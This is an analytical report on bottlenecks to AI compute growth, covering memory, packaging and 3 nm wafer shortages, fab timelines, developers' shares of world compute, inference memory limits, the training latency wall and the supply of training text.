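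High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits beside the processor and feeds it data quickly. It consists of stacked DRAM, the type of memory that phones and computers use. In the last major manufacturing step, advanced packaging, TSMC mounts the processor and the HBM stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, because ordinary packaging can't fit enough connections between them. TSMC calls its version CoWoS. A failure during this step can ruin both the processor and the memory.

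Because every chip needs all three parts, output follows a simple rule:

chips = min(P/p, M/m, K/k)

Here P, M and K are the supplies of processor wafers, memory and packaging, and p, m and k are the amounts one chip needs. Suppose a designer has enough processors for 1.2 million chips, enough packaging for 1 million and enough memory for 900,000. Memory is the binding constraint, so the designer can make 900,000 chips. Increasing the memory supply by 20% would raise output by only 11%, to 1 million chips, because packaging would then run out.

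The brokerage Longport cites an estimate that a 1-gigawatt data center filled with Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation of chips, would take about 61,000 processor wafers, nearly all 3 nm, and 170,000 DRAM wafers. Printing them would occupy about 3.5 EUV lithography machines, worth $1.2 billion, while the data center would cost $50 billion. A shortage of these machines can therefore hold up an investment about 40 times their price.

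### Packaging, then memory

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates how much of the world's supply of each part went into chips designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. In late 2024 and early 2025, these four designers took nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS packaging. TSMC expanded its CoWoS capacity from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 at the end of 2025, and their share fell to between 80% and 85%.

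Memory then became the scarcest part. In the second half of 2025, the four designers used nearly all of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Their share rose partly because new US export controls shut out Chinese buyers, but mainly because their chips used much more of it. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of HBM, compared with 141 in the older H200. The designers' spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% of component costs at the start of 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025.

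The quarterly HBM figures are rough because suppliers do not consistently report HBM revenue separately, but the shortage is well established, since all three suppliers had effectively sold out. Some customers reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and EUV machines.

Memory makers cannot easily relieve the shortage by switching ordinary DRAM capacity to HBM. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that a bit of HBM takes about three times as much wafer area as a bit of ordinary DRAM. If sales of phones, computers and other consumer devices fell by a quarter, the ordinary DRAM saved would equal nearly 80% of 2026 HBM demand in bits, but the same wafers would make only enough HBM to meet about a quarter of that demand. Ordinary DRAM has also become about as profitable as HBM, so AI companies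 may have to pay more to persuade memory makers to switch.

### The shortage of 3 nm wafers

Processors looked much less constrained. The four designers used only about 11% of the world's leading-edge wafers in 2024 and 2025, and phone and computer makers used most of the rest. AI companies could get more wafers by outbidding those makers, without waiting for new fabs.

The 11% figure overstated the room for growth because it combined 3 nm and 5 nm wafers. Epoch AI's estimates imply that only about 40% of those wafers were 3 nm at the end of 2025, and the main AI chip families were all moving to 3 nm. In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues estimated that AI would use just under 60% of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. Their figures are not directly comparable with the 11% because they also include the general-purpose processors and networking chips in AI servers.

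With 60% of 3 nm wafers, AI companies could increase their supply by two-thirds by taking the rest. With 86%, they could increase it by only about a sixth. Further growth would have to come from new fabs or a newer process.

Phone makers are the most likely source of extra wafers in the meantime, because expensive memory is raising phone prices and reducing sales. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a quarter of the phone industry's 3 nm wafers for 2026 could make about 1.5 million of Google's TPUv7 chips. Those chips would add about 3.5 million H100-equivalents to the roughly 20 million that manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025, but making them would also require enough memory and packaging.

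TSMC was slow to expand. The AI boom began in late 2022, but the company's capital spending did not pass its previous peak until 2025. It now does not have enough cleanrooms, the dust-free halls that must be ready before machines can be installed. Chiam and colleagues expected supply to fall short of demand for two years.

*TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"* (박, 2026), a Korean account of TSMC's October earnings call, reports that the company expects an even tighter market in 2027 than in 2026. TSMC said it had checked whether customers would have the power and money to use the chips, and had sent a team to inspect US data center sites, and that demand still exceeded supply. TSMC has an interest in reassuring investors, but it would also bear much of the cost of building too much. If its assessment is right, chips will constrain the industry more than electricity will in 2027.

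### When new fabs will deliver

TSMC plans $60 billion to $64 billion of capital spending in 2026, mostly on advanced processes, according to *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). The company normally stops adding capacity for a process once capacity reaches a target, but TrendForce reports that it is making an exception for 3 nm. In October, TSMC added another fab in Tainan and moved up its Arizona schedule, 张 reports in *台积电法说会*.

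| TSMC's new 3 nm fabs | Planned start of volume production |
|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second fab | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, additional fab | First half of 2028 |
| Kumamoto, Japan, second fab | 2028 |

Output will take time to build up after each of these dates. In the meantime, TSMC is converting 5 nm equipment to 3 nm and getting more wafers out of existing lines.

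TSMC has nearly 25 construction projects under way and has promised another $100 billion for Arizona, but it says the schedule there depends on the market. Developing a new process and bringing it to high-volume production takes five to seven years. The supply of chipmaking equipment could also become an obstacle. In July TSMC foresaw no bottlenecks in its expansion, but by October it described that supply as tight.

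TSMC's total capacity has historically grown only about 5% to 9% a year. Production of AI chips has been able to grow much faster because AI companies took wafers from other customers and each new generation of chips provided more computing power per wafer. As AI's share of TSMC's wafers approaches 100%, AI companies run out of wafers to take from other customers.

Memory makers are expanding too. Wang (2026) reports in *SK Hynix accelerates Yongin fab timeline by 12 years* that the company will spend 1,100 trillion won (about $710 billion) on three South Korean sites over the coming decades. SK Hynix warned that even its accelerated construction schedule would not meet projected demand from AI. In *2027 memory capacity reportedly sold out as buyers quietly lock in supply*, Han (2026) cites industry sources who said in August that manufacturers had already allocated much of their 2027 capacity.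 SK Hynix expects the shortage to last through 2030.

### Why memory makers fear overbuilding

SK Hynix could afford to build much faster. Its operating profit for the third quarter of 2026 was 83 trillion won, about 80% of revenue (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). Its planned capex for the whole year was at least 40 trillion won, roughly half of that quarter's profit.

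Chipmakers are cautious about adding capacity partly because an idle fab costs nearly as much as a running one. When there is too much capacity, each maker therefore has an incentive to keep producing, and prices can fall a long way. Makers also have to commit money years before they know what demand will be.

A slowdown in AI investment could cause a glut even if AI companies kept buying more memory every year. Suppose a memory maker sells 100 units a year and builds for demand that doubles annually, giving it capacity for 400 after two years. If demand instead grows by half each year, it reaches only 225, and 44% of the capacity sits idle.

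A drop in HBM orders would also affect the rest of the memory market. Figures from Chiam and colleagues imply that HBM makes up about 9% of 2026 DRAM demand, measured in bits. If AI companies canceled half their HBM orders, the freed wafers could make enough ordinary DRAM to meet about 13% of all DRAM demand, because ordinary DRAM needs only a third of the wafer area per bit.

*Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (Wang, 2026) reports that a rally in memory stocks stalled in July over fears of oversupply. By late October, SK Hynix's shares were just over 50% below their mid-year peak. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) also warns of future overcapacity.

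SK Hynix's forecast of a shortage through 2030 assumes that AI investment holds up. The forecast also helps the company persuade customers to sign long-term agreements, which already cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. These agreements make it safer to build capacity because they shift some of the risk to buyers, as long as the buyers can pay. But makers that fear a glut will probably still build less than their customers want, which would prolong the shortage.

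### Growth in new computing capacity

Shortages have not stopped rapid growth. Epoch AI has found that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which means it doubles every nine months. The sixfold growth in 2023 was exceptional because it started from a low base and companies were rushing to buy Nvidia's new H100 after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The slower growth since then is therefore weak evidence that a ceiling is near.

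There are signs of further slowing since 2024, but they are not statistically significant. The upper end of the 90% interval for Epoch AI's estimates of individual chips and quarters is typically about twice the lower end, so a modest slowdown would be hard to detect. The slowing may also be a lull between chip generations. Nvidia recently began shipping Rubin, but it had not yet recorded any Rubin sales in the quarter that ended in July. If this is a lull, additions should pick up once Rubin sales appear in the data. If they do not, shortages of memory and 3 nm wafers become a more likely explanation.

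Broadcom's shipments of Google's chips, by contrast, rose 65% from the previous quarter to about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The computing capacity of those shipments doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents, because the newer chips are also more powerful. These figures cover only one supplier and one quarter.

Component supply is growing more slowly than computing capacity. If TSMC reaches about 100,000 CoWoS wafers a month at the end of 2026, as analysts expect, its average packaging capacity for the year will be about 1.6 times that of 2025. For new computing capacity to grow 2.5-fold, each packaging wafer would have to provide about 1.6 times as much computing power as in 2025. The gain per wafer in 2025 was only about 1.3-fold. The move to 3 nm should help, and chip designers can also use packaging from Intel, Amkor and ASE, but better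 chips will have to provide more of the growth than they did in 2025.

The total stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, while the amount added each year is growing 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the stock will grow about 2.7-fold in 2026 and 2.6-fold in 2027, and its growth rate will gradually approach 2.5-fold a year.

### How much of the world's compute the leading developers use

OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to grow faster than the world's supply of chips by taking a larger share of it. In May 2026, Epoch AI's Josh You illustrated how this could take the two companies from a 20% share to about 80% within five years. The illustration assumes that both quadruple their compute annually, as OpenAI did in 2024 and 2025, while the world's total keeps tripling, as it did in 2025. After t years

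share = 20% × (4/3)^t

For now, You expected OpenAI and Anthropic to keep outgrowing the industry, because OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its 2025 spending, and Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in a single quarter. The largest cloud companies, by contrast, were increasing capex by about 70% a year. Since AI chips also become about 30% more cost-effective each year, You inferred that the world's compute would grow two- to threefold a year.

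OpenAI's plans imply some slowing in the growth of its power capacity. It forecast capacity in the low double digits of gigawatts for 2027, up from 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. If it reached 12 gigawatts by the end of 2027, capacity would have grown 2.5-fold a year, compared with threefold before.

The remaining compute is also in use. Google and Meta use some of it to recommend videos and advertisements. The rest runs openly available models and supports smaller developers and research in fields such as biology and robotics. Much of this compute is committed under long-term contracts. The price of renting AI chips had risen about 30% in 2026 by the time You wrote, probably in large part because OpenAI and Anthropic were competing for them. The two companies' growth could therefore slow well before they use all the available compute.

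Epoch AI has since published fuller estimates. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these figures for the end of 2025.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
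| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 2.9 million H100-equivalents. That is 18% of the world's operational compute if 16 million H100-equivalents were running, or 24% if slower installation limited the total to 12 million. All five developers used about 6.1 million, or 38% to 51%. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes that counting the compute cloud companies use to run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models differently could change those two developers' figures by 10% to 25%.

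The next table shows how long each group could quadruple its compute every year before it needed the world's entire supply.

| Group | Share at end of 2025 | Years left if world compute grows 3x a year | Years left if it grows 2.5x |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 18% | 5.9 | 3.6 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 24% | 4.9 | 3.0 |
| All five developers | 38% | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| All five developers | 51% | 2.3 | 1.4 |

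The rows for all five developers are a pessimistic case, because there is no good evidence that Google DeepMind or Meta's lab is growing fourfold a year. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the headroom would run out between the end of 2028 and late 2031. The date depends more on how fast world compute grows than on which estimate of their present share is right.

You expects growth to slow, but not stop, when the headroom runs out. If the leading developers' growth falls from fourfold a year to the world's rate of 2.5- to threefold, their compute will double every eight or nine months instead of every six. To keep quadrupling their compute every year, the industry would have to more than double its annual capital spending each year from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. You thinks that would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth.

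Even if capex stopped growing, developers could keep using their existing compute to train new models and look for better methods, and the stock of compute would still grow. Suppose capex levels off just after the stock has tripled in a year, and chips keep getting 30% more cost-effective each year. The stock would grow by a factor of about 1.9 in the first year, 1.6 in the second and 1.5 in the third.

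## Memory bandwidth, interconnect and latency

Chips often calculate below full speed because they have to wait for data to reach them. Counts in H100-equivalents don't account for these delays, so an industry that doubles its count can get less than twice the useful work, or more than twice if the new chips have better connections.

Four properties describe how a chip gets its data. In the table, the capacity and speeds of an H100 come from SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications*, and the latencies come from *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024).

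| Property | Meaning | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory capacity | How much data the chip's HBM can hold | 80 gigabytes |
| Memory bandwidth | How much data can pass between the HBM and the processor each second | 3,350 gigabytes a second |
| Interconnect | The links between chips | 450 gigabytes a second within a server of 8 chips, 50 between servers |
| Latency | The delay before even a tiny message arrives | About 1 microsecond for one message, 10 for a server's 8 chips to combine results |

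Data move more slowly the farther they have to go. A comment on the forum post *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference* attributes this to geometry, because a flat chip's capacity for arithmetic grows with its area while its connections grow only with the length of its edge. For links between chips, an *AI Rack Tutorial* (2025) from the Hot Chips conference recommends optical links only where copper wiring won't work. Copper carries fast signals only a few meters, so chips joined by the fastest links are usually in the same rack.

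Whether a task runs into these limits depends on its arithmetic intensity, the number of operations it performs per byte moved. For data in the chip's own memory,

speed = min(peak arithmetic, memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

An H100 can do about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations and read 3.35 × 10^12 bytes from memory each second, so a task must do about 600 operations per byte read to use all of the chip's arithmetic capacity. A task that does 60 operations per byte would leave 90% of that capacity idle.

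### Serving a model

Language models generate one token at a time because each token depends on the ones before it. For every token, the chip has to read all the model's weights (its learned parameters) from memory and do about two operations with each.

A model with 70 billion parameters stored at 8 bits (one byte) each fills 70 of the H100's 80 gigabytes of memory. The chip can read these weights about 48 times a second, so with one user it produces at most 48 tokens a second. It can do enough arithmetic for about 14,000 tokens a second, since each takes 140 billion operations. To reach that rate, roughly 300 sequences (separate conversations or tasks) would have to share each reading of the weights. Only a busy service can reliably fill such a batch, which is why inference has economies of scale.

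Memory capacity usually runs out first. The chip stores intermediate results for every token in a sequence so that it doesn't have to recompute them at each step. This store, called the KV cache, takes about 160 kilobytes per token at 8 bits for Meta's Llama 3 70B, a typical design of this size. A sequence of 10,000 tokens needs 1.6 gigabytes, so the 10 gigabytes left on the chip can hold only six such sequences.

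Linking chips helps because eight H100s can split one copy of the weights and use the rest of their combined 640 gigabytes of memory for context. The figures below are for sequences with 10,000 tokens of context each and exclude the time chips spend communicating.

| Setup | Sequences at once | Tokens a second for each | Tokens a second per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| One H100 | 6 | 42 | 250 |
| Eight linked H100s, memory full | 347 | 42 | 1,800 |
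| Eight linked H100s, 40 sequences | 40 | 198 | 990 |

The linked chips produce about seven times as many tokens as eight separate ones would. In the last row, each user gets tokens almost five times as fast as with a full memory, but each chip produces little more than half as many, so the cost per token nearly doubles.

Even the full group uses only about 13% of the available arithmetic capacity. The chip can read the weights once for several sequences, but it must reread each sequence's own context for every new token. If each context takes up 1.6 gigabytes, an H100's memory bandwidth limits it to about 2,000 tokens a second, regardless of its memory capacity. With 100,000 tokens of context per sequence, the limit would be about 200 tokens a second.

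AI agents put more pressure on memory because they work in long sessions. SemiAnalysis reports that operators move stored context out of HBM into ordinary DRAM or solid-state drives and bring it back when a session resumes. They also send each session to a machine that already holds the relevant context, since much of it repeats from one request to the next. Reading a prompt takes less memory bandwidth per token than writing a reply, because all the prompt's tokens are available at once and can share each reading of the weights. Arithmetic is therefore usually the limit when reading a prompt. Some operators run the two jobs on separate groups of chips.

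### Measuring the supply of inference

If inference depends so much on memory, operations per second could be a misleading measure of supply. An alternative is total memory bandwidth. Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips shipped since 2022 have a combined bandwidth of 70 million terabytes a second (90% interval 68 to 75 million), and that this total has grown 4.1-fold a year (90% interval 4.0 to 4.5). These figures count all chips shipped, some of which are not yet running.

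Computing capacity has grown more slowly, at 3.3-fold a year by Epoch AI's estimate. The comparison is rough, because growth rates for totals that start near zero depend heavily on the first few quarters. The totals themselves are easier to compare. Seventy million terabytes a second is the bandwidth of about 21 million H100s, and manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents of arithmetic by the end of 2025. The average chip therefore has about as much bandwidth per unit of arithmetic as an H100, so memory bandwidth has not fallen behind despite the shortage of HBM.

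Total bandwidth also doesn't capture the benefit of linking chips. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which accounts for arithmetic, memory and communication between chips. Li combined the index with chip sales in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* and found that capacity for agentic inference (running AI agents) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing capacity could thus do about 1.8 times as much agentic inference as a year earlier.

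Tests of individual systems show even larger gains. SemiAnalysis found that Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 linked chips, achieved up to 65 times the performance of well-tuned H100s at the same 8-bit precision. AgentPerf, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, replays the work of real coding agents and counts how many a system can serve at once. According to Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*, the GB300 rack served 57.5 agents per chip and the older H200 served 1.4. That is a 41-fold difference, although the newer chip does only about 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations a second.

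Such ratios exaggerate the usual gain. Artificial Analysis' *All articles* says that AgentPerf counts only agents that receive their first and later tokens fast enough. A system that barely meets those targets scores close to zero, even if it could do plenty of work for less demanding users. The 65-fold figure is also a best case. Li's estimate for the whole stock of chips is much lower, partly because older chips remain in use.

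The right unit for forecasting an inflection point depends on what the chips will do. Operations per second are a reasonable measure for large training runs, which usually have high arithmetic intensity. For inference, they can hide a slowdown or suggest a false one. If limited electricity held growth in computing capacity to 1.8-fold a year, but each unit of capacity still became 1.8 times as useful for agents each year, agentic capacity would grow 3.2-fold a year, faster than raw computing capacity grows now. If usefulness per unit stopped improving instead, growth in agentic capacity would drop from 4.6-fold to 2.6-fold a year with no change in chip production. Monthly additions to agentic capacity would fall by more than a third and take about six months to return to their previous level.

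Some of the gain probably cannot continue for long. Halving the number of bits in each calculation roughly doubles a chip's speed and halves the data it has to move. But Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) notes that number formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, which leaves little or no room for further cuts. Enlarging the group of linked chips helps most when the old group was too small for the model and its stored context. One year of data isn't enough to tell how much of the 1.8-fold gain came from such changes.

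### Dividing a training run among chips

Training has a different problem, which is how to divide one run among hundreds of thousands of chips that have to keep exchanging results. A developer can always find enough text to keep one chip busy, and loading that text is easy. *MLSYSIM* (2026), a mathematical model of AI infrastructure, puts the flow for text at under 1 megabyte a second, although images and video need much more.

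In each training step, the model processes a batch of text layer by layer, then works backward through the layers to calculate how every parameter should change. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph analyze four ways to divide the work.

| Method | What each chip or group of chips handles | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | A copy of the whole model and part of the batch | Groups must combine their changes to every parameter at each step |
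| Tensor parallelism | Part of the arithmetic in each layer | Chips exchange partial results at every layer |
| Pipeline parallelism | Some of the layers | Chips sit idle until earlier layers finish |
| Expert parallelism | Some of a model's specialized parts, or experts | Each expert sees only part of the batch |

Every parallelism method eventually divides the work into pieces that are too small. In large-scale tensor parallelism, doubling the number of chips halves the arithmetic each one does but cuts its communication by only about 29%, so at some point the links can't move data fast enough.

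Pipelines waste time in another way. If a pipeline has N stages and the developer splits the batch into m pieces, each stage is idle for this share of the time in a simple schedule:

(N − 1)/(N − 1 + m)

With 16 stages and 16 pieces, the chips are idle 48% of the time. With 64 pieces, this falls to 19%, but each piece is smaller, so the chips must read their weights more often for the same amount of arithmetic. Newer schedules can eliminate the idle time if there are roughly twice as many pieces as stages.

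Developers can scale further by combining the methods. If network traffic were the only consideration, developers who made a cluster 16 times larger would do best to increase tensor parallelism fourfold and double both data and pipeline parallelism.

### The critical batch size

Larger batches would give each chip more work to do between exchanges. A batch is a sample, though, and past a certain size a bigger sample adds little information about how to improve the model. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use this approximation for the improvement from one step:

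improvement = maximum improvement/(1 + b*/b)

Here b is the batch size and b* is the critical batch size, which gives half the maximum improvement. Doubling the batch from b* gives two-thirds of the maximum, so the developer processes twice as much text for a third more progress. With much larger batches, extra chips do calculations that hardly improve the model.

The critical batch size grows as models get better, since smaller errors are harder to detect in a sample. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that it grows in proportion to training compute to the power 1/6. A training run with ten times the compute could then use batches only about 1.5 times as large. They also cite a DeepSeek study that found a power of about 1/3, which would allow batches 2.1 times as large. This difference compounds with every tenfold increase in compute and matters more than any likely improvement in chips.

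### The latency wall

A training step cannot take less time than its longest chain of dependent operations. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph model a network of L blocks, each with two matrix multiplications on the way forward and two on the way back. If each takes at least a time τ, a step takes at least 4Lτ. In a run lasting time T with batches of b tokens, the model can therefore see at most

D = bT/(4Lτ) tokens

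The researchers take τ as 9 microseconds, partly from measurements on Nvidia's A100 and partly to allow for the network. With 100 blocks, a step lasts at least 3.6 milliseconds, and a three-month run has time for about 2.2 billion steps. At 4 million tokens each, the model sees about 9 quadrillion tokens. A common rule for using compute efficiently is to have 20 tokens for each parameter, which here implies a model with about 440 trillion parameters. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so

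largest run = 6 × (D/20) × D = 0.3D²

The resulting limit is about 2 × 10^31 FLOP, roughly 20,000 times the highest compute estimate for any model released so far. Because D is squared, halving the latency or doubling the batch quadruples the limit. A two-month run would lower it to about 10^31. Training a smaller model on more text, which developers often do because small models are cheaper to run, would also lower it, to about 2 × 10^30 at 200 tokens per parameter.

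Efficiency falls long before that. The researchers count a run as inefficient when it uses less than 80% of the arithmetic that a single chip can sustain. In their full simulation, runs on H100s in servers of eight crossed that threshold at 2 × 10^28 FLOP. They also tested better hardware, and simulated both dense models and sparse ones, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

| Hardware | Threshold for dense models (FLOP) | Threshold for sparse models (FLOP) |
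|---|---|---|
| H100s in servers of eight | 2 × 10^28 | 7 × 10^28 |
| Same, with a tenth of the latency | 1 × 10^29 | 7 × 10^28 |
| Same as first, with the fastest links between all chips | 4 × 10^29 | 7 × 10^29 |
| Both improvements | 5 × 10^31 | 1 × 10^32 |

The first row is already out of date, because Nvidia's current racks link 72 chips instead of 8. The paper gives an approximate formula that treats each linked group as one large chip. Each chip in a GB200 rack does roughly 2.5 × 10^15 16-bit operations a second and has roughly 8 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth and a 400-gigabit network connection. With these numbers, the formula gives a threshold near 2 × 10^29 FLOP, ten times higher than for H100 servers. With the 800-gigabit connections of the GB300, the threshold rises to about 3 × 10^30, the level at which latency would start to reduce efficiency anyway. These figures could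 easily be wrong by a factor of ten, since the formula squares most of its inputs and raises one to the fourth power.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that training compute would grow 4.2-fold a year. If it grows at that rate from the estimated 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP for GPT-6 Astra, the largest run would pass the old threshold in late 2028 and the GB200 threshold in mid-2030, and reach the latency wall in 2033. Epoch AI's 2024 study put the latency limit between 3 × 10^30 and 10^32 FLOP, a range that includes Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's estimate. This agreement is weak confirmation, because Erdil worked at Epoch AI and both estimates use similar reasoning.

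The biggest uncertainty is the batch size. When the researchers replaced their assumption with DeepSeek's, the efficiency threshold for H100s rose from 2 × 10^28 to 3 × 10^33 FLOP, which they consider rather optimistic. But they also assumed that chips never fail and that sparse models spread their work evenly, so real runs will be less efficient than simulated ones.

### Training at several sites

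A developer that can't get enough power at one site can split a training run across several. Data parallelism suits this because the sites combine results only once per step, and the amount of data they exchange depends on the size of the model, not on the number of chips at each site.

Suppose two sites train a model with 1 trillion parameters and exchange their changes as 16-bit numbers, which comes to 2 terabytes in each direction. To finish the exchange in ten seconds, they need a link that carries 1.6 terabits a second each way, equal to the combined network bandwidth of just four H100s. With many sites, each would need up to twice that bandwidth. Optical fiber can carry this, but a long private route takes time and money to build.

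Distance adds little delay at present. Light takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometers through fiber, so sending results and receiving the combined version adds 10 milliseconds to a step that lasts seconds. Tensor parallelism would be impractical over the same distance, because each pass through a 100-block model requires some 400 sequential exchanges, which would add at least two seconds. Distance would also bring the latency wall closer. If the extra 10 milliseconds raised the shortest possible step from 3.6 to 13.6 milliseconds, the largest three-month run would fall from about 2 × 10^31 to 1.6 × 10^30 FLOP, which is still about ten times the largest run that Epoch AI has projected for 2030.

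Google showed that the approach works for a leading model when it trained the first Gemini Ultra, announced in 2023, in several data centers joined by its own network, using roughly 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Training over the ordinary internet started on a much smaller scale. In 2024 the startup Prime Intellect used chips on three continents to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on 1 trillion tokens (about 6 × 10^22 FLOP). The participants trained separately for about 100 steps at a time, then averaged their results in compressed form. This cut the traffic about 400-fold, but copies of the model that train separately become different from one another, which can make learning less efficient.

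For a developer with its own fiber, then, the network is unlikely to prevent a multi-site run of the size projected for 2030.

### Which limits stop growth

The limits differ in what a developer gains by doubling its chips.

| Limit | Gain in useful work from doubling the chips | Ways to relax the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth in inference | Twofold | Faster HBM, more sequences per reading of the weights, smaller stored context |
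| Memory capacity in inference | Twofold, or more if linking the chips frees memory | Larger linked groups, cheaper memory for idle sessions |
| Network bandwidth in training | 1.6- to 1.7-fold | Faster networks, larger linked groups |
| Latency in training | None | Larger batches, fewer layers, longer runs |

The first three limits make growth more expensive but don't stop it. In inference, a provider can serve twice as many users with twice as many chips, even if each chip runs inefficiently. In training, a developer past the efficiency threshold still gets some benefit from every added chip. Chips that would otherwise have supported 4.2-fold annual growth in training compute would support 2.6- to 2.9-fold growth. Better networks could postpone or partly reverse this slowdown.

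Only latency sets a hard limit, and that limit applies only to a single training run. A developer that reached it could still use more chips for experiments, inference or other models. But the developer would probably run short of money before reaching the limit. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that a run of 10^30 FLOP, a twentieth of the latency limit, would cost over a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices. Chips have become cheaper since then, but by less than a factor of two if their performance per dollar improved 30% a year.

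These estimates leave out reinforcement learning, where latency could matter sooner because a model has to write each attempt at a task one token after another. At 100 tokens a second, an attempt of 1 million tokens takes almost three hours. Extra chips allow more attempts at the same time, but they can't make a single attempt much faster. As developers train on longer tasks, each round of learning will take longer unless models write faster or need fewer tokens.

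## Training data

According to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025), pretraining compute grows about fourfold a year, while web text grows by only about 3% a year. If both trends continue, developers will eventually have more compute than they can use on new text. Forecasters predict when this will happen by comparing the amount of text a training run needs with the amount people have published, and their central estimates fall in the late 2020s. Developers can delay it by getting more out of the same text, and a growing part of training uses no web text.

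### How much text a training run needs

Training on D tokens takes about C = 0.3D² operations, as in the calculation of the latency limit. That formula combines six operations per parameter for each token with the Chinchilla rule, DeepMind's finding from 2022 that compute goes furthest with about 20 tokens per parameter. Solving for D gives the text a run needs:

D = √(C/0.3)

The amount of text needed therefore grows with the square root of compute. A training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, the size Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030, needs about 816 trillion tokens. Quadrupling compute doubles the amount of text needed, so if training compute grows fourfold a year, finding twice as much text postpones the limit by one year.

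Many models use more than 20 tokens per parameter, including small models that developers train on extra text. Sparse models, also called mixture-of-experts models, need more too. *Slowdown After 2028* cites research in which sparse models did best with three to six times as many tokens per active parameter as dense models. It also cites Meta's finding that 40 tokens per parameter was best for its dense Llama 3 model, which would imply up to 240 per active parameter for a very sparse one. Training a model with compute C and r tokens per parameter takes √(rC/6) tokens.

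| Training compute (FLOP) | 20 tokens per parameter | 100 (a small model with extra text) | 240 (a very sparse model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 18 trillion | 41 trillion | 63 trillion |
| 9.4 × 10^26 (estimate for GPT-6 Astra) | 56 trillion | 125 trillion | 194 trillion |
| 2 × 10^29 | 816 trillion | 1,826 trillion | 2,828 trillion |

The table overstates how much text recent models need, because part of their training compute goes to reinforcement learning. The ratios of 20 and 240 are the most efficient ones rather than minimums, so a developer short of text can train a larger model on less text and accept a somewhat worse result for the same compute.

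### The stock of public text

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, updated in 2024) gives the best-known estimate of the supply. It puts Google's index at about 250 billion web pages, with an average of 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and four bytes per token, which works out to about 440 trillion tokens. Allowing for uncertainty in each figure gives a median of 510 trillion and a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

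Much of this text is too low in quality to be useful for training. Villalobos and colleagues judged that developers could use 10% to 40% of the deduplicated text without losing much performance. They also assumed that training on the same text several times could multiply the effective amount of data by three to five. With both adjustments, they estimated the effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens.

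The largest known training sets had 10 to 15 trillion tokens in 2024 and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. On that trend, a single run would use the whole effective stock between 2026 and 2032, most likely in 2028, when such a run would take about 5 × 10^28 FLOP. If developers used five times the Chinchilla rule's ratio of tokens to parameters, the stock would run out a year earlier, with a run of about 6 × 10^27 FLOP.

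Dataset sizes kept to this trend for at least a year. Alibaba's Qwen 3 and Meta's Llama 4 Scout, both released in 2025, used 36 trillion and 40 trillion tokens. Compute is a better guide for the period since then, and it suggests that the text will run out slightly later. If the compute used in the largest training run grows fourfold a year from the estimate for GPT-6 Astra, it will reach 6 × 10^27 FLOP in early 2028 and 5 × 10^28 in mid-2029. If a lack of power or chips slows that growth, the text will last longer still. Pretraining progress sped up in 2026, so there is no sign yet that a shortage of text is holding it back.

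Other sources could add to the stock, though most would buy only a year or two.

- **Images and video.** Epoch AI estimates that the internet holds about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. At 22 tokens for each, a guess based on efficient encodings, they would add roughly 400 trillion tokens. (Epoch AI's wide range for 2030, up to 20 quadrillion tokens, includes them.) Few studies have tested how much they improve a model's command of language.
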